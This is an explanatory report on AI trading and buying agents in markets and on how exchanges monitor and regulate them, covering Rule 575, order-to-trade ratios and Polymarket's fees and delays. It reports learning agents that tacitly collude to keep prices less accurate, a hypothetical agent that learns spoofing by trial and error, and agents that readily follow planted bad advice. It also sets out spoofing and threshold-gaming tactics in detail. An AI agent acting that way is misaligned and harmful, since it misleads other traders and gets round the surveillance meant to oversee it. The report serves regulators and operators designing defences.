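Informed traders make prices more accurate, but every purchase that moves the price towards the asset's value also reduces the buyer's profit. Each informed trader would therefore prefer everyone to trade less aggressively. Competition normally prevents this, because any trader who holds back leaves profit for the others.

The standard model of such trading, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, shows how prices become less accurate when informed traders hold back. In Tran and Yu's version, if an asset is worth $3 more than the market expects, two competing informed traders push the price up by $2 on average. Two traders acting as a cartel push it up by only $1.50 and earn an eighth more between them. The cartel raises the average squared error of the price, *D*, by about 40 per cent.

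Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, usually with two learners, and ended each session only when every learner's strategy had gone unchanged for a million periods. The learners earned more than they would have under competition, whether random trading was light or heavy. As they traded more cautiously, the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

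The programs reached this outcome by two routes, one of which resembles the price war described above. When random trading is light, the price reveals whether a trader has traded too aggressively. When many investors also ignore the asset's value, their trades soften the effect of informed orders on the price, which leaves a profit worth protecting. In these conditions, the programs learned to trade aggressively whenever the price strayed far from its usual level. This cost all of them money, and the prospect of such losses kept each program trading cautiously.

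The other route involves no threat, only a bias in how the programs learn. When random trading is heavy, a large order sometimes coincides with a burst of other orders in the same direction and loses badly. The program then rates that order as a poor choice and stops placing it, so it never gets the further results that would correct the rating. If an order does well by luck, the program keeps placing it until its average result settles at the true figure. The program therefore corrects its overestimates of large orders but not its underestimates, and ends up trading too timidly. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

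Tran and Yu reproduced the second route. Their Q-learning traders moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet when one of them traded more aggressively, it profited and the other never reacted, so an investigator looking for threats would have found none. Language models that Tran and Yu only prompted earned competitive profits or less in the same market, and none punished a rival unless instructed to. But one small model, trained by trial and error against copies of itself, earned about as much as a cartel would when random trading was heavy. It had learned to order as many units as the value shown in its prompt, whatever its rival did, which amounts to restraint when there is that much random trading.

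In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that their traders have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters to anyone who wants to prosecute the traders' owners, but people who rely on the price still get a less accurate one.

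A stronger reason for caution is how long Q-learning takes. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second, that is between eight months and about 1,600 years, and no real market stays the same for so long. A firm could train its trader in a simulation first, but the trader would have learned restraint against simulated rivals and might not show it against real ones. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes follow-up work in which traders that plan ahead also create bubbles together and then sell their holdings, causing sharp reversals.

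### Buying agents that take the first offer

Buyers' agents can distort a market too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, agents order meals or hire contractors for invented customers. A buying agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. To test for bias, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses, so an unbiased agent would choose each about a third of the time. They repeated their experiments five times.

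Bansal and colleagues found that each model they tested chose the first offer to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. The third offer usually had almost no chance. They estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models, so the bias came from when an offer arrived, not where the business was listed. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for other offers.

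When agents favour the first offer they receive, a seller can gain more from speed than from quality. Suppose an agent takes the first offer 70 per cent of the time without comparing, and otherwise picks the best of three. Among equal sellers, one that always replies first then wins 80 per cent of orders, which is within the range that Bansal and colleagues measured. A restaurant with the best food that replies first only a third of the time wins 53 per cent, so its owner would do better spending money on faster replies than on a better cook. But if the agent skips the comparison only 40 per cent of the time, the fast restaurant wins 60 per cent and the good one 73 per cent, so quality can still pay best at the low end of the measured range.

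First-offer bias could damage rankings as well as individual purchases. A platform that ranks businesses by completed orders would put the quickest to reply at the top, and customers would read the list as a guide to quality. In freight, the surest way to reply first is to quote without checking anything, so the bias would reward the careless quoting that large numbers of requests already encourage.

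When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. The incentives suggest that businesses would neglect quality to gain speed, but Bansal and colleagues did not observe this because the businesses in their market could not learn from past sales.

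### Many copies reacting alike

When thousands of buyers or traders use the same model, one piece of news or one software update can make them all change what they buy or sell at once. This changes prices and order counts even if the goods have not changed. In the simulated freight market described earlier, agents sharing a model crowded onto one carrier. If an update then made the model prefer another carrier, a ranking based on bookings would change suddenly even though neither carrier had improved or declined.

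Averaging normally protects a price from individual mistakes, because one trader's error offsets another's. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out how correlation weakens this protection. If each of *N* agents makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

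Adding agents reduces the variance that comes from their individual differences, but not the variance they share. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, but the evidence for that trend is weaker than it looks because seven models make only 21 pairs, and these overlap, with each model appearing in six.

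Correlated behaviour among agents did no harm when their shared judgement was sound. In a simulated market with one asset, Ross and colleagues found that replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value. They then gave all the agents the same stream of comments, which claimed that the official estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the price error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Each setting had only three runs. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow bad advice.

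Other results conflict on whether agents follow the crowd. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), experiments at the Federal Reserve found that language-model agents did so less than people, while a separate study found that models copy analysts' ratings shown to them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes experiments by Hansen and Lee in which agents started to follow others, though reluctantly, once their instructions stressed profit. The closest evidence on a sudden switch comes from shopping, where Allouah and colleagues found that a model update can substantially shift market shares, as cited in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026). This is thin support for a worry that people often state with confidence, and none of it measures a switch by agents in a live market.

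### From simulations to live markets

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often those conditions occur. Most of the simulated markets have a fixed list of participants, so no new carrier joins when prices are high and no shipper leaves the platform. The researchers also wrote the agents' instructions and knew the true costs and values, which made distortion easy to measure. A real operator usually has to estimate a carrier's cost from incomplete records.

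Small design choices can even reverse a result, as the contrast between collusion and "The Crash" shows. An operator therefore cannot use a bankruptcy rate or price increase from one of these papers as a forecast. It can use the papers to decide what to measure, such as the gap between prices and costs on routes with few carriers, the number of sellers each buyer contacts, and the share of orders that go to the first reply.

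Field evidence is strongest for ordinary pricing software. The German petrol study used real prices and found higher margins, but the software it examined predates language-model agents. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This does not show that AI caused the growth, because firms with growing power over prices may have more reason to buy such tools. For ratings and other written signals, the best field evidence is still the Freelancer.com study, in which people operated the software themselves.

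Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to have produced public data at scale. In financial markets, Goldstein says that limited data also hold back field studies of AI traders, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the usual measures of herding to live agents.

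Operators could fill some of this gap, because they hold records that outside researchers lack. Tran and Yu's test requires a market that can be copied, and an operator cannot copy a customer's private agent. They suggest testing such an agent in a replica of its market, or cutting prices in some live markets and comparing those markets with similar ones left alone. The second method would give less precise results, but it would show how agents respond to a price cut when real customers and money are involved.

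## How exchanges police conduct that no statute names

Operators of financial exchanges hold detailed records of every order, and the law requires them to use those records to monitor their markets. An American futures exchange that stopped monitoring would break the conditions on which it operates, whereas an online shop can choose whether to investigate odd behaviour by its customers.

### A duty to watch the market

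The CFTC supervises American futures exchanges through a list of core principles. Under the fourth, which FindLaw's *Core Principle 4* (2025) reprints, an exchange has "the capacity and responsibility to prevent manipulation, price distortion" and disruptions of settlement. Price distortion is listed separately from manipulation, so on a plain reading an exchange has to deal with a distorted price even if nobody manipulated it. Under the detailed requirements in FindLaw's *General requirements* (2025), an exchange must continually evaluate data on individual traders, monitor prices and volumes in real time, and "make a good-faith effort to resolve conditions" that disrupt the market or threaten to. The last requirement is only to make an effort, so an exchange can fail to resolve those conditions without breaching it.

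According to the federal regulations in eCFR's *Compliance With Rules* (2012), another core principle requires every futures exchange to ban certain known abuses, such as wash trading, in which a trader in effect trades with itself. The exchange must also ban any other trading practice that it "deems to be abusive", so Congress doesn't have to foresee every harmful tactic.

Stock exchanges have similar duties under the Securities Exchange Act. They must design their rules to prevent manipulation and "to promote just and equitable principles of trade" (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). A later section of the Act, also on govinfo, requires each exchange to enforce its rules "absent reasonable justification or excuse". If it fails to, the Securities and Exchange Commission can censure it, restrict its operations, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke that registration.

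In the EU, the duty comes mainly from *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 16 requires trading venues to maintain systems for preventing and detecting manipulation and insider dealing. Venues must also report to the authorities "without delay" any order that "could constitute" either one.

A second EU law, MiFID II, adds a duty that does not depend on abuse. *Article 48 Systems resilience, circuit breakers and electronic trading*, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority, requires a venue's systems to be "able to ensure orderly trading under conditions of severe market stress". In Britain, *MAR 5.3A Systems and controls for algorithmic trading*, from the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires platforms to ensure that trading algorithms "cannot create or contribute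 to disorderly trading".

None of these laws covers a freight marketplace. But Kalshi is a registered futures exchange, so the American duties already apply to the bots that trade there.

### Rule 575, clause by clause

CME Group, which runs four American futures exchanges, used to punish disruptive trading under very general rules. One prohibited "dishonorable or uncommercial conduct" and another prohibited acts detrimental to the exchange's welfare. In *Adoption of New Rule 575 (“Disruptive Practices Prohibited”)* (2014), the company gathered the tactics it knew about into a single rule. The current version is in the notice *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (July 2026).

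| Part of Rule 575 | What it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Opening duty | Orders must aim at real trades, and other messages must have a legitimate purpose | Good faith |
| A | Orders the trader plans to cancel, or to change so that they do not trade | Intent |
| B | Messages that mislead other participants | Intent |
| C.1 | Messages that overload or delay anyone's systems | Intent |
| C.2 | Messages that could disrupt the exchange's systems | Intent or recklessness |
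| D | Messages that disrupt orderly trading or fair execution | Intent or recklessness |

Clause A prohibits spoofing, placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is executed. Suppose a trader wants to sell 20 contracts at a good price. She offers them and then enters bids for 400 contracts just below the market price. Other traders mistake the bids for real demand and buy her 20 contracts, and she then cancels her bids. She also breaches clause B, because she meant to mislead. A typical breach of clause C.1 is "quote stuffing", where a trader sends so many messages that rivals' computers fall behind.

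When Congress changed the law in 2010, it named only three disruptive practices: spoofing, buying or selling at a worse price than the best one on offer, and intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange sets its official daily prices. Clause D extends the third prohibition to the whole day, so a trader can break the exchange's rule at noon through conduct that the statute names only at the close.

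CME Group also still uses its older general rules against disruptive practices that Rule 575 does not cover. On an exchange with such rules, a tactic that no specific rule mentions is not clearly permitted. General rules let the exchange act against the first person to try a harmful tactic, but they make it harder for honest traders to know what is allowed.

CME Group counts requests for quotes as messages under clauses B, C and D, so a similar rule would cover the freight marketplace agent that sends 5,600 of them for one load. Its principal has a legitimate purpose, getting a cheap haul, and does not intend to mislead carriers or overload their systems. Clause C.2 would not apply if the platform's own computers handled the requests easily. Under clause D, the operator would have to show reckless disregard for the harm to other people's dealings. A shipper who has never heard of the problem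 is hardly reckless, but one who carries on after the operator has explained it may well be, so a warning could make the same requests a breach.

Rule 575 is of little use against some of the distortions found in the experiments. Informed traders who hold back send fewer or smaller orders, but each order is genuine. Sellers' agents that keep prices high are also willing to trade at the prices they quote. An exchange's wider duty to prevent price distortion may still apply, but the exchange would need another rule to act on it.

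### What the exchange's staff weigh

CME Group lists 18 factors that its staff may consider, and they may also consider others. Some concern purpose, such as whether a trader wanted to move the price or to change a position. Staff can work out most of the rest from the trading record, including the size of an order compared with the market, how long it stayed open, its place in the queue and what the trader was doing in related markets. The latest list also includes industry best practice for designing, testing and monitoring automated trading systems, which the 2014 list did not.

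An order can count as spoofing no matter how long it stays open. If CME Group promised to ignore any order that stayed open for a full second, honest traders could easily follow the rule, but a spoofer could cancel after 1.01 seconds. A learning agent might find that gap by trial and error. A partial execution does not prove good faith either, because someone may trade against a spoofer's order before the spoofer can cancel it.

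To limit the uncertainty, CME Group also describes conduct that it accepts. A trader may cancel a genuine order when circumstances change, and may place orders at several prices to hold a place in the queue. In some markets, the exchange divides each trade among the waiting orders in proportion to their size, which encourages traders to ask for more than they expect to get. CME Group allows this if the trader could pay for the full amount. *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (May 2026 edition) specifies which assets and credit lines count towards that ability to pay. An agent marketplace could similarly let an agent bid for fifty jobs in the hope of winning five, as long as the agent could do all fifty.

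CME Group says that "volatility alone" does not create a presumption of disorder, because prices also move when a market absorbs news. Staff can look instead at signs listed by the CFTC, such as whether price changes correlate with trading volume, volatility has dramatically reduced liquidity, and a futures price still follows the price of the underlying good. These signs resemble *D* and λ, the earlier measures of accuracy and liquidity, but CME Group sets no threshold for any of them.

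Its guidance on large orders is stricter. An order may breach Rule 575 because of its size if it makes the market disorderly, though staff may consider urgent circumstances when they decide whether the order broke the rule and what the penalty should be. Staff could therefore consider that the pension fund has to sell by Friday, but the deadline would not exempt the fund from the rule.

### How a new technique gets a name

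The July 2026 notice named as a violation a technique that the exchange had not described before. The fastest traders compete to get an order to the exchange first after a signal, such as a price change in another market. On a line that carries ten billion bits a second, a 150-byte order takes 120 nanoseconds to send. A trader who sends the first 100 bytes before the signal needs only 40 nanoseconds to send the rest afterwards.

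If the signal never comes, the trader has to get rid of a half-sent order. One way is to corrupt its checksum, a number the receiving equipment uses to detect damaged data, so that the equipment discards the message. CME Group had already prohibited deliberately corrupted and incomplete messages. But a trader could get the same head start by redirecting a well-formed message to the wrong address, or by sending fragments of messages until the signal arrived.

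The notice added question and answer 26, which covers both methods and gives an example of each. It prohibits transmissions that someone "intentionally, systematically, or recklessly" structures to break the exchange's technical standards or obstruct normal processing. It also covers irregular messaging designed to gain speed or avoid limits on the number of messages, so small variations on the two examples would probably fall under it too. CME Group published the notice on 30 July, effective 13 August, subject to CFTC review.

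CME Group describes this as codifying a prohibition, which suggests it already considered the methods wrong. A firm that redirected messages in June could reply that nobody had told it they were. That reply is weak for this technique, because engineers have to build it on purpose and its only use is to get ahead of other traders. A firm would have a better case if its agent had found an unnamed tactic without any instruction. But neither firm could plead ignorance after publication.

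### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent repeats the spoofing pattern described above sixty times in one day, each time offering 20 contracts and bidding for 400. Federal regulations require the exchange's surveillance software to load the day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the close, flag unusual patterns, and be able to reconstruct the sequence of events (eCFR). The software flags this agent because its large bids nearly always disappear just after the small sale.

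An analyst then replays the order book to look for an innocent explanation. According to the FCA, British standards require software that can do this, along with "an appropriate level of human analysis". Perhaps the large bids offset a risk in another market and the agent cancelled them when that risk disappeared. Similar bids may also have often traded on other days.

This step matters because even accurate software flags many agents whose behaviour was harmless or useful. Suppose one agent in 1,000 spoofs, and the software flags 99 per cent of spoofers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 99 spoofers and 999 honest agents, so about ten alerts in eleven would be wrong. An operator that automatically suspended every flagged agent would mostly suspend honest ones.

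If the analyst still has a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation, the exchange must open an investigation. It can demand documents from the firm, because traders must accept its jurisdiction before getting access. For an AI agent, useful records would include its instructions, logs, test results and a list of recent model changes. The exchange normally has 12 months to finish the investigation.

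Staff must write a report whether or not they find grounds for a violation. If they do, they submit it with a recommendation on discipline. They can send the firm a warning letter instead, but only once in 12 months for the same violation. On a stock exchange, a firm facing discipline has a right to specific charges, a chance to defend itself and written reasons, and the penalties range from censure to expulsion. An EU venue must also report to the authorities any order that could amount to manipulation, without waiting for proof.

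This process suits punishment better than prevention. The software may not flag the agent until the next day, and within a year its provider could have replaced the model several times. Freight carriers that start padding their quotes within minutes need faster protection. Exchanges have faster tools, including limits on orders per trade and the power to cancel trades.

### When the agent chose the tactic

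Suppose the agent's principal told it only to sell at the best price, and the agent learned by trial and error that placing large bids and cancelling them in time helped it do so. Clause A requires an intent to cancel when placing the order. The principal had no such intent, and the rule applies to "persons", which software is not. But the principal can't simply blame the software, because the rule also applies to anyone who causes an order to be entered.

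CME Group can infer intent without a confession if the conduct was more likely than not meant to have the prohibited effect, and it does not accept ignorance as a defence. If a human trader repeats a tactic sixty times, that is good evidence of purpose. A learning agent repeats the tactic that earned the most reward in training, so its repetitions are much weaker evidence of what its principal wanted.

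Recklessness is easier to apply. CME Group adopts a court's definition, under which reckless conduct "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of it. A firm that tested its agent, tracked how often the agent cancelled orders and could stop it at once would probably not be reckless if the agent found a new disruptive tactic. A firm that noticed large profits alongside thousands of cancelled orders and did not investigate would be in a weaker position. But ordinary care is hard to define for learning agents, because firms have had little time to develop common practices. Also, only clauses C.2 and D cover recklessness, so the exchange would have to charge the firm with disrupting the market instead of spoofing.

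Failure to supervise may fit the case best. In 2014 CME Group said that an accidental order did not breach Rule 575, though it might breach another rule. The current notice adds that firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and limit errors and "system anomalies". A firm that does not may breach clause C.2, clause D or a separate rule on supervision. The exchange then has to judge the firm's controls but need not determine the agent's intent. Brokers also cannot use a customer's instructions as an excuse, which may matter to companies that run agents for other people.

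The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Its definition of manipulation includes placing or cancelling orders, by algorithm or otherwise, in ways that disrupt a trading system or make genuine orders harder to identify. The orders must also have a further effect, such as giving, or being likely to give, a misleading signal about demand. The agent's 400 bids would fit this description even if nobody had planned them.

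A rule worded around effects avoids the question of what an agent intended, but it also covers more innocent conduct. A faulty program that repeatedly posts and withdraws orders may mislead other traders as badly as a spoofer does. Authorities can allow for this when they decide which cases to pursue and how severe the penalties should be. An operator that copied the wording would need to do the same, for example by slowing the faulty program down and suspending only firms that ignored a warning.

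### What ESMA expects of firms that use AI

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, issued by the EU regulator ESMA in February 2026, is not binding and addresses trading firms and national supervisors more than exchanges. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor the detailed standards under it specifically address AI, so it applies the existing rules on algorithmic trading. Those rules cover any order whose price, timing or quantity a computer has set, even if a person approves the order before it goes out.

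A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules and must be able to suspend the algorithm without asking the provider. If one company's algorithm generates orders and another company executes them, ESMA holds the executing company responsible. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS says it is unclear how this would work in practice.

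Firms must test an algorithm again after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the system. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. Even a new sentence in a language model's instructions could therefore require a test, since Fish and colleagues found that agents charged different prices when their instructions were worded differently. The definition is harder to apply to an agent that learns from every trade, because ESMA does not say how much drift should lead to a new test.

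ESMA also expects firms to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but CMS points out that this may not be possible with many AI tools. A language model can always write an explanation, but that explanation may be a poor guide to what the model does, as may the talk of retaliation in Tran and Yu's experiments.

ESMA advises that firms must set "hard blocks", which traders cannot override, to stop any order beyond a fixed price, size or number of messages. It also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower level. When firms set these limits, they should consider the risks of trading signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI. If an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, the limit must also apply to the total. Applying limits to totals would also help in freight, where an agent could get around a limit of 50 requests per batch by sending 112 batches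 for the same load.

The tests and limits in the briefing apply to one firm at a time. An agent may pass every test by itself and still keep prices high or crowd onto one carrier when it interacts with other agents. The owner is unlikely to notice this from its own records, but the operator can see everyone's orders.

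## Charging for orders, slowing them down and replacing bids

An operator can make a distorting tactic less profitable without waiting for an investigation to finish. It can charge for orders, delay them, or change how the market turns bids into prices. These changes apply to everybody, so honest participants lose a little money or time, but their reputations aren't harmed.

### Limits on orders per trade

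EU law requires trading venues to calculate how many orders each member sends for every trade it completes. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/566 gives the formula for this order-to-trade ratio:

ratio = (total orders ÷ total transactions) − 1

The venue calculates it by number and by volume, and a member breaks the limit by exceeding the venue's maximum on either measure. Messages that change or cancel an earlier order also count as orders.

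Suppose an agent posts 4,000 offers of ten shares each, cancels 3,900 of them and sells the other 100 in full. It has sent 7,900 messages and made 100 trades. Dividing messages by trades and subtracting one gives a ratio of 78. The ratio by volume is also 78 because every order is the same size. An agent that posted thousands of one-share offers and made a single large trade would have a low ratio by volume but a very high one by number.

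But useful traders also send many messages. Dealers, also called market makers, have to update their offers whenever the price moves. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) finds that after a Canadian regulator began charging for messages in April 2012, message traffic fell by 30 per cent, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9 per cent. *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) examines a penalty that the Italian stock exchange introduced in the same month. The number of shares on offer fell sharply, and each trade moved the price further.

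Oslo's exchange had better results with a fee on traders who sent more than 70 orders per trade. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found that liquidity there held up. They attribute the difference to the fee's design, which exempted orders that helped other traders, such as those that stayed open for more than a second. Three national episodes are too few to prove this, but the explanation is plausible because a market maker could avoid Oslo's fee by leaving its offers in place.

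In the freight marketplace, the agent that sends 5,600 requests for one load has a ratio of 5,599. Requests do not add to liquidity the way a market maker's offers do, so charging for them is less risky. But an agent that books nothing has no ratio, which is one reason to charge per request instead.

A small charge could greatly change an agent's behaviour. Suppose honest quotes for a haul are spread evenly between $900 and $1,100. The cheapest of *n* quotes then averages 900 + 200/(*n* + 1) dollars, and the *n*th request lowers that average by 200/(*n*(*n* + 1)) dollars. If requests are free, the agent asks all 200 carriers and expects to pay about $901. If each request costs 50 cents, the same amount a carrier spends on preparing a careful quote, the agent stops at 19 because the twentieth would save only 48 cents. It expects to pay $910 for the haul plus $9.50 in fees, while carriers avoid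 $90.50 of wasted work by preparing 181 fewer quotes.

### The race to trade on stale prices

A fee per message does little about the race that follows news, in which dealers try to correct their quotes before faster traders accept the stale ones. An exchange that handles messages strictly in order of arrival gives the whole gain to the trader whose message arrives first, even by a millionth of a second.

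Ordinary market data do not show how common these races are, because the order book does not record losing orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 days in 2015, which include the failed attempts. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

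Each race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price step. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act as a tax of about 0.005 per cent on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, because market makers would no longer have to charge everyone for the risk of being too slow.

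A speed bump gives the owners of stale offers more time to change or cancel them. Some messages have to be exempt from the delay, because if all were delayed equally, a cancellation would gain no time on the incoming order. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second but can itself reprice certain waiting orders without delay. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second in 2015 and exempted traders who posted offers above a minimum size.

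Researchers disagree about how TSX Alpha's order delay affected the wider market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha gained while liquidity across all Canadian exchanges got worse. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so neither study isolates the delay's effect.

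In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a more thorough redesign, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction where everyone who trades pays or receives the same price. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $110 while an offer to sell at $100 is still waiting. In a continuous market, the first buyer pays $100. In the auction, every trader who saw the news in time bids for the share, and competition pushes the price towards $110, so the slow seller loses little.

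Being slightly faster also helps less often. If one trader is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that applies to about one piece of news in a thousand. Everyone has to wait for the auction, but the wait is trivial for an investor who plans to hold the share for a year.

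Batching could be useful outside finance too. A freight operator could collect quotes for ten minutes and give them to the buying agent together, in random order. This would remove the reward for replying first, which was the main distortion in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market. It would also give carriers time to check a route before quoting. An agent that took the first quote in the list would still choose badly, but no carrier could profit from that by replying quickly.

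### Fees and delays at Polymarket

Polymarket tried both fees and delays in 2026, mainly in contracts that pay a dollar if a crypto asset such as bitcoin rises over the next few minutes. Bots had been watching for moments when Polymarket's odds lagged behind the price on the big crypto exchanges. According to *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026), they bought when the odds were near 50 per cent and sold moments later, once the odds had caught up.

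In January Polymarket began charging takers in its 15-minute crypto markets. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* set the fee at 78 cents for 100 shares costing 50 cents each, or 1.56 per cent, falling towards zero as the odds approached certainty. Chepkova gave the peak as about 3.15 per cent. A small move in the bitcoin price changes the odds most when they are near 50 per cent, so slow makers can lose the most there. At those odds, a bot that bought 100 shares at a quote one cent out of date had gained a dollar before the fee and kept 22 cents after it.

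Polymarket paid all the fees to makers from 9 to 11 January and 20 per cent of them the following week. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* quotes a trader who welcomed the change because "the platform doesn't take anything for itself", which was true only for those first three days. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis of blockchain records for the data company Dune, reports that net fees came to $23.7 million by 30 March and that makers received about 20 to 25 per cent.

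Polymarket also changed how long it held taker orders before executing them, so that makers could withdraw stale offers.

| Period in 2026 | Delay on taker orders in crypto markets |
|---|---|
| Until about 18 February | 500 milliseconds |
| After that, for a time | None |
| By early June | 250 milliseconds |
| From 17 August | 50 milliseconds |
| From 4 September | 150 milliseconds |

Traders noticed the February removal themselves. *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*, a report by the crypto news site Protos, quotes one who complained of "No announcement, no changelog, nothing". The February date is approximate and comes from *How to build a Polymarket trading bot (after new rules edition)*, a guide by the pseudonymous NinE X. Polymarket's developer changelog records the August and September changes but does not explain them.

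The length of the delay determines whether a maker can withdraw an offer before a bot trades on it. Suppose bitcoin jumps, a bot needs 20 milliseconds to send an order, and a maker needs 100 to withdraw an offer. With no delay, the bot's order executes first. With a 50-millisecond delay, it executes after 70 milliseconds, which is still too soon for the maker. With a 150-millisecond delay, it would arrive after 170 milliseconds, and the maker can withdraw in time. A person posting offers by hand would rarely be fast enough even then, so the delay mainly protects makers who use bots.

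The 250-millisecond delay had a loophole, because takers could cancel while they waited. Suppose a trader orders shares at 50 cents, and a quarter of a second later the shares are equally likely to be worth 52 or 48 cents. If the maker's offer is still there, a trader who cancels only after a fall gains an average of one cent a share without risk, while one who cannot cancel gains nothing on average. From 5 June Polymarket stopped accepting cancellations during the delay, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). It also reserved the money for the order, and resending the order or dropping the connection no longer helped.

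Bots kept trading after the fee came in. Armani classified takers by how often they traded between 15 February and 15 March. Bots made up 62 per cent of volume in the 15-minute markets and 55 per cent in the newer five-minute ones, against 31 per cent in markets lasting four hours or more. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bots made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while casual traders averaged about four.

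These figures cannot show whether the fee worked. Armani gives no bot share from before January, and the delay ended within days of the start of the period, which would have helped fast takers just as the fee was hurting them. The classification also covers only takers, so a bot that switched to posting offers would no longer appear in the figures. The rebate was meant to encourage posting offers, and traders quoted by DeFi Rate in January expected bots to start doing so.

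Later changes to the fees may have weakened the deterrent for the heaviest traders. Polymarket's *Fees* gives this formula for *C* shares at price *p*:

fee = *C* × rate × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The crypto rate on that schedule was 0.07, so the fee on 100 shares at 50 cents was $1.75. Buying them at a price one cent out of date gained $1 before the fee and lost 75 cents after it. According to Polymarket, the highest rate in any category has been 0.05 since 20 November, which makes the peak fee on 100 shares $1.25. The same trade now loses an ordinary trader 25 cents, but takers on the top rebate tier get 60 per cent of the fee back, so they pay 50 cents and make a profit of 50 cents. Makers now also need high volumes to earn a rebate, with standard payments starting at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*.

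Polymarket once limited users to a sustained rate of five orders a second, but in 2026 it raised the limit to 80 and then to 200, with the same limits for cancellations. It also paid users to keep offers open. For college basketball games in March, an offer had to stay open for at least 3.5 seconds to earn a reward.

Other platforms have chosen very different delays. In June, Polymarket's own market in perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no end date, began holding takers' orders for 20 milliseconds (Polymarket, 2026). The crypto exchange Kraken exempts its ten most liquid perpetual markets from its delay to avoid slowing active trading there (*Maker Protection*). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) found that Crypto.com delayed customers' sports bets by three seconds and exempted market makers. In three seconds a market maker can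 react to a goal that the customer has also just seen, so the delay could take away much of the customer's chance to trade on events in a game.

### Changing the price that settles a contract

Polymarket's clearest success came from changing how a contract pays out. Its five-minute bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February, originally compared the price of bitcoin at the instant the contract opened with the price at the instant it closed. A trader holding the "up" side could therefore buy bitcoin on a large exchange in the last few seconds, push the price just above the opening price and collect the payout.

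Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50 per cent. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the odds were near even as at other times. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

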